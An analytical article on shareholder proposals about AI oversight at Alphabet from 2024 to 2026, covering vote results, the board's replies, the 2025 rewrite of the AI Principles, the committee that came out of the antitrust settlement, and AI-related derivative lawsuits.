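For 2025 the group of filers grew from three to eleven and included several European pension investors. Anders Schelde, chief investment officer of the Danish fund AkademikerPension, presented the proposal in his *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12* (2025). Glass Lewis recommended it for a third year, saying that an independent review "could benefit shareholders". Glass Lewis backed only four of the twelve shareholder proposals in that year's proxy statement.

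ISS's 2025 recommendation is unclear. SHARE had publicized both advisers' support in 2023, but *Alphabet urged to address AI-related risks of targeted ads* (2025), a press release it issued two days before the meeting, mentions neither adviser. This is weak evidence that ISS changed its position, since the release also omits Glass Lewis's support. A change could help explain the fall in votes, but support for other social proposals fell too. Support for a report on children's online safety dropped from 14.2% in 2024 to 9.3% in 2025, while support for equal voting barely moved. The advertising proposal still won more votes than any other shareholder proposal in 2025 except equal voting.

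### Whether the proposal could return in 2026

The 2025 result left the proposal open to exclusion from the ballot. This was its third vote in three years, so it needed 25% support to be protected from exclusion, and it fell about 1.3 billion votes short. The 2022 proposal is not one of the three votes because SHARE withdrew it before a vote.

The fall in support in 2025 did not change this outcome, because the 18.56% from 2024 would also have been too low. Reaching 25% would have required far more of the outside vote than the proposal had ever won. Under the current rule, Alphabet could exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject until the 2029 meeting, when the 2025 vote would be too old to count. Alphabet could still choose to print one, and SHARE could try a different subject, as it did in 2026 with a proposal on the Audit Committee's charter.

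## 2024 to 2026: making a board committee responsible for AI

After two votes on what Alphabet discloses about its algorithms, Trillium turned to which directors are responsible for AI. For the June 2024 meeting, it asked the board to amend the charter that sets out the Audit and Compliance Committee's duties. New wording in the charter's "purpose" section would make the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and for "ensuring management's comprehensive and complete implementation of its AI Principles".

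Google first published its AI Principles in 2018, setting out seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and listing uses of AI it would not pursue. Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024) describes the principles as putting avoiding harm "above business considerations". Trillium argued that nobody outside the company could tell how the board resolved conflicts between avoiding harm and business interests.

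### The case for changing the charter

Much of Trillium's evidence concerned how quickly Google was releasing generative AI. In August 2023 the New York Times reported that Google was working on AI tools for at least 21 kinds of personal and professional tasks, including life advice, and described this as a shift from the company's earlier caution. The next month Google let Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, connect to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive accounts. One commentator called the release "a mess", and Google warned people not to give Bard any data they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

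These examples show that the company was rushing. They are weaker evidence that Google broke its principles, and none of them shows what the board knew or did.

Trillium also argued that many of Alphabet's shareholders own stock in hundreds of other companies. If Alphabet's AI harmed the wider economy, those investors could lose more on their other holdings than they gained from Alphabet's profits. They therefore have a financial reason to care about harms that never appear in Alphabet's accounts. But Trillium did not estimate the size of these harms, and directors owe their legal duty to Alphabet and its shareholders as such, not to the shareholders' other investments. The argument was linked to the charter through the first AI Principle, "Be socially beneficial", which would have given the committee a reason to consider effects outside the company.

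### Alphabet's reply and Trillium's answer

The board replied that the committee already oversaw AI. The charter covered broad categories of risk, including legal, reputational and privacy risks, and AI could affect any of them. The board said that adding AI by name would bring "no incremental benefit", while broad categories let the committee adapt as risks changed. It also said that meetings of the full board "regularly and extensively covered AI issues", and that a topic's absence from the charter did not indicate how much time the committee spent on it.

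That last point is reasonable, but a few pages later, in its answer to SHARE's advertising proposal, the board cited the same charter's explicit mention of human rights as evidence of good oversight. By that reasoning, naming AI in the charter would presumably have had some value too.

Trillium responded in an exempt solicitation on 8 May 2024, pointing out that Microsoft had already put "responsible artificial intelligence" in the charter of one of its board committees. It also cited a new failure, the historically inaccurate pictures that led Google to stop Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, had called the results "completely unacceptable". Trillium added that Google had restructured its small internal AI ethics team in January, after the team lost its leader, and that the board's statement did not mention this.

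Trillium then cited three forms of AI oversight that ISS considered acceptable:

- The full board or a committee is responsible for AI, or considered it during the year.
- At least one director has expertise in AI.
- The company has an AI ethics board or a similar body.

According to Trillium, Alphabet appeared to meet none of the three items on ISS's list, apart from "unsupported assertions" in the board's statement. This was probably Trillium's weakest argument. ISS offered the items as alternatives, and the board had said in its proxy statement that it discussed AI regularly, which is enough for the first. Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, is also a computer scientist, although that is not quite the same as expertise in AI. Trillium could fairly object that the board gave no details, but ISS's list did not require a charter amendment.

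In its solicitation, Trillium said it suspected the board opposed the change in order to limit directors' liability. It argued that an explicit duty would give shareholders a clearer basis for holding directors responsible through votes, engagement and litigation. Trillium offered no evidence of the board's motive, but later lawsuits make it possible to examine its argument about litigation.

### Why support fell

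The proposal received 934,927,468 votes for and 11,693,251,050 against, or 7.40% support. Outside support, estimated from the equal-voting result at the same meeting, was about 23–24%. A year earlier, Trillium's algorithm proposal had won 17% overall and probably a narrow majority of the outside vote.

Investors were still interested in AI. On the same ballot, Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked for an annual report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks* puts support for the proposal at 17.61%, which implies that about 54–56% of outside votes were in favor. By Alphabet's totals, Arjuna's proposal received 1.29 billion more votes than Trillium's, so at least three in ten outside votes went to the misinformation report but not to the charter change. SHARE's advertising proposal did slightly better than Arjuna's.

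A better explanation is that investors are more willing to ask a company for information than to tell a board how to organize itself. PRI's *Performance Review of Audit and Compliance Committee* records 8.36% support in 2023 for an independent assessment of whether the same committee could oversee risks to public well-being. That was roughly 27% of the outside vote, close to Trillium's result in 2024. The 2023 proposal asked for a published report, so its result seems to reflect investors' reluctance to second-guess the committee more than the form of the request.

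Trillium's wording may also have lost it votes. Directors usually oversee management, but Trillium asked the committee to ensure "comprehensive and complete" implementation of principles as broad as being socially beneficial. A cautious investor could support making a committee responsible for overseeing AI and still object to that requirement.

Even some supporters accepted the board's account of the facts. PRI lists six institutions that said in advance they would vote for the proposal. One of them, EdenTree Investment Management, said it would codify oversight the committee was already performing. EdenTree still thought this was worth doing, but other investors may have concluded that the amendment would change little.

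The proxy advisers' recommendations could explain much of the gap. ISS and Glass Lewis both backed SHARE's proposal in 2024. Trillium's solicitation cites no recommendation from either adviser on its own proposal, but it was published a month before the meeting, probably before either had issued one. A result this far below SHARE's suggests that at least one adviser opposed the charter change, though the vote total alone is not proof.

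### Trillium's climate proposals

The 2024 result was above the 5% needed to resubmit a proposal after a first vote, so Trillium could probably have tried again. A second vote would have needed 15% to allow a third, which would have taken just over twice as much outside support as in 2024.

Trillium instead filed proposals on Alphabet's climate goals in 2025 and 2026, both of which involved AI because of its demand for electricity. By 2030, Alphabet aims to halve its emissions from a 2019 baseline and run on carbon-free energy around the clock. Trillium Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2025) notes that emissions had risen 48% by 2023, and that Alphabet named data centers as the main cause. Trillium asked for yearly disclosure of whether and how the company would meet its goals. It also warned that more efficient models might not solve the problem,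 because cheaper AI could increase demand enough to cancel out the savings. Hopes for such models had grown after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that needed fewer resources.

By 2024 emissions were 51% above the baseline. PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans* reproduces the 2026 request, for a report on how Alphabet would meet its commitments given the power needs of its planned data centers. Trillium suggested that the report include a stress test of Alphabet's strategy and an estimate of how much carbon the company would have to remove from the air. These were much more specific than the disclosures Trillium had suggested for algorithms in 2022. The board answered that Alphabet's environmental reports already covered the subject. Support was about 8% and then 7%, too little to prevent Alphabet from excluding a third version in 2027.

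### The 2025 changes to the AI Principles and the charters

In February 2025 Google rewrote the AI Principles that Trillium had wanted the committee to enforce. According to SHARE, Google removed its commitment not to pursue AI that could cause overall harm, including weapons and surveillance technology that violates international norms. Alphabet had told shareholders in its 2024 proxy statement that the principles ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose violates international law and human rights. The new version still refers to international law and human rights as standards for Google's oversight of AI, but no longer lists applications that Google will not pursue.

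Trillium's amendment would have made the committee responsible for seeing that management followed the principles, but Google could still have made this change to them. Shareholders would, however, have had a particular group of directors to ask about it. SHARE complained that investors could not tell whether the board had even known of the change.

On 22 October 2025 the board split the Audit and Compliance Committee's work between two committees. The revised charter, published as Alphabet's *Audit Committee*, limits that committee's specific risk duties to financial matters, operations and infrastructure. The charter of the new committee, published as Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The same three directors sit on both committees, and Roger Ferguson chairs both.

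Neither charter mentions AI, human rights or data privacy. The old charter had named data privacy, and it had included human rights since 2020. In 2024 Trillium had argued that AI deserved the same explicit treatment as privacy, security and human rights.

### The lawsuit behind the Risk and Compliance Committee

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the filings-site analysis, suggests that SHARE's later proposal on AI oversight "moved the company" before the vote, because Alphabet had already created the new committee by then. The court record points to a different cause for the committee's creation.

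In 2021 two public pension funds, from Detroit and from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, filed derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's officials on its behalf. They alleged that Alphabet's directors and executives had failed for over a decade to deal with the risk that Google was breaking antitrust law. The two sides reached a preliminary agreement in April 2025, and the board approved it that month. Alphabet agreed to create the committee, overhaul its compliance system and spend $500 million on both over ten years. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the changes must stay in place for at least four years, that shareholders would receive no payment and that Google denied wrongdoing.

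Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) quotes the defendants' lawyer telling the judge that "the committee is a hundred percent this lawsuit". Both sides had a reason to emphasize the suit's importance, since they wanted the judge to approve the deal. But the dates support the claim, because the board agreed to the committee months before SHARE filed its proposal for 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports the judge's entry of final judgment, and the board adopted the new charters the same day.

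The pension funds' lawyers in the case argued that better compliance would help prevent Google from using its dominance to favor its own AI products. That concern is narrower than Trillium's, and the settlement terms they describe do not name AI among the committee's responsibilities. The settlement explains why compliance work moved to a new committee, but not why human rights appears in neither charter.

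### SHARE's 2026 proposal

SHARE took up the charter question for the 2026 meeting, again on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. SHARE (2026) names Parnassus Investments, an American fund manager, and the Danish pension company PFA as co-filers. The filers asked for formal committee oversight of the responsible development and deployment of AI, including risks to human rights. The committee would discuss significant matters with the full board and review how Alphabet carried out its AI policies. This role was more conventional for directors than the one Trillium had proposed, because the committee would not have to ensure complete implementation.

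The filers had stronger material than Trillium did in 2024. Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on technical infrastructure, had risen from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. Google had agreed to pay $68 million over claims that its voice assistant secretly recorded conversations, and had settled lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed minors. SHARE also cited a Glass Lewis survey in which 63% of the large American companies in the S&P 100 had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee. Almost half of the American investors who responded wanted that responsibility written into a charter or similar document.

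One weakness was the choice of committee. The filers asked to amend the Audit Committee's charter, although the board had just narrowed that committee's responsibilities and moved most non-financial risk to the new committee. An investor who agreed with the filers about AI could reasonably think the duty belonged with another committee.

Alphabet (2026) replied that the full board oversees AI with help from three committees. The Risk and Compliance Committee covers AI risks "as needed", the Audit Committee handles infrastructure, and the Compensation Committee deals with AI talent. The board also cited its directors' technical knowledge and Google's annual reports on responsible AI. It again presented the AI Principles as a guide dating from 2018, without mentioning that Google had rewritten them.

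SHARE answered that Alphabet explained this division of work only when a shareholder proposal prompted it to, and that spreading the duty so widely left nobody clearly accountable. The new committee's charter supports that concern, because it says the committee "shall not be responsible" for risks that the board or another committee oversees directly. Since Alphabet says the full board oversees AI, it is hard to tell from the charter which AI risks, if any, the committee must examine.

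The proposal still won only about 3.7% of the vote, with 461 million votes for and 11.863 billion against. The table compares it with other votes on AI and on the committee.

| Year | Subject of proposal | Support | Outside support (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Disclosure about algorithms (Trillium) | 17.0% | 53–55% |
| 2023 | Independent review of the Audit Committee | 8.4% | about 27% |
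| 2024 | AI in the Audit Committee's charter (Trillium) | 7.4% | 23–24% |
| 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 17.6% | 54–56% |
| 2026 | AI in the Audit Committee's charter (SHARE) | 3.7% | about 12% |
| 2026 | Assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | about 29% |

Between 2024 and 2026, support for the charter change halved, and support for action on misinformation fell by almost half. The misinformation proposals differed, since in 2026 Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked for an outside assessment instead of an annual report by the board. Even so, a general retreat by investors explains this second fall much better than the first. SHARE's campaign materials, from 29 April and 5 May, cite no voting recommendation from ISS or Glass Lewis, so the advisers' role in the result is again unclear.

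A similar proposal is unlikely to come to a vote soon, because the current rule would let Alphabet exclude one until the 2030 meeting. SHARE's 2026 proposal fell about 155 million votes short of the 5% required on a first vote. It is so similar to Trillium's that Alphabet could count it as the second vote on the same subject, which would require 15%.

### Lawsuits and directors' accountability

Trillium had argued that naming AI in the charter would make it easier to hold directors responsible in court. Shareholders have since begun to sue the leaders of other technology companies over AI. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* describes three derivative suits against executives at Microsoft and Adobe. The suits accuse the executives of failing to disclose how their companies train AI or of giving inaccurate information about their AI strategies.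 In August 2026 a shareholder brought a similar case against Apple's directors and officers.

Microsoft has the charter language that Trillium recommended, but it is unclear whether such language would help shareholders win a lawsuit. Shareholders who accuse a Delaware company's directors of poor oversight generally have to prove bad faith, for example by showing that the directors set up no system for monitoring a serious risk or knowingly ignored warnings. In the Apple case, the *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants knew the company was violating copyright and an Illinois law on biometric data. Proving this would depend on what each defendant knew, regardless of the duties a charter assigned to them.

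A separate copyright case shows how a committee's charter could matter. Book publishers suing Google claim that its staff discussed whether using certain books for AI would be "highly problematic" and could bring fines of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Wire's *Several Book Publishers Sue Google for Stealing Copyrighted Work*. If those discussions took place, a shareholder would want to know whether the warning reached the board. A committee with an explicit duty to oversee AI would have more reason to ask for such warnings, and its members could less easily argue that AI was outside their remit.

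The same duty could also protect directors, because minutes showing that a committee met, received reports on AI and acted on them would be good evidence against a claim of bad faith. The antitrust case is another reason to be cautious about charter language. By 2023 the old committee's charter listed competition among the risks it oversaw, and the pension funds still accused the board of neglecting that risk.
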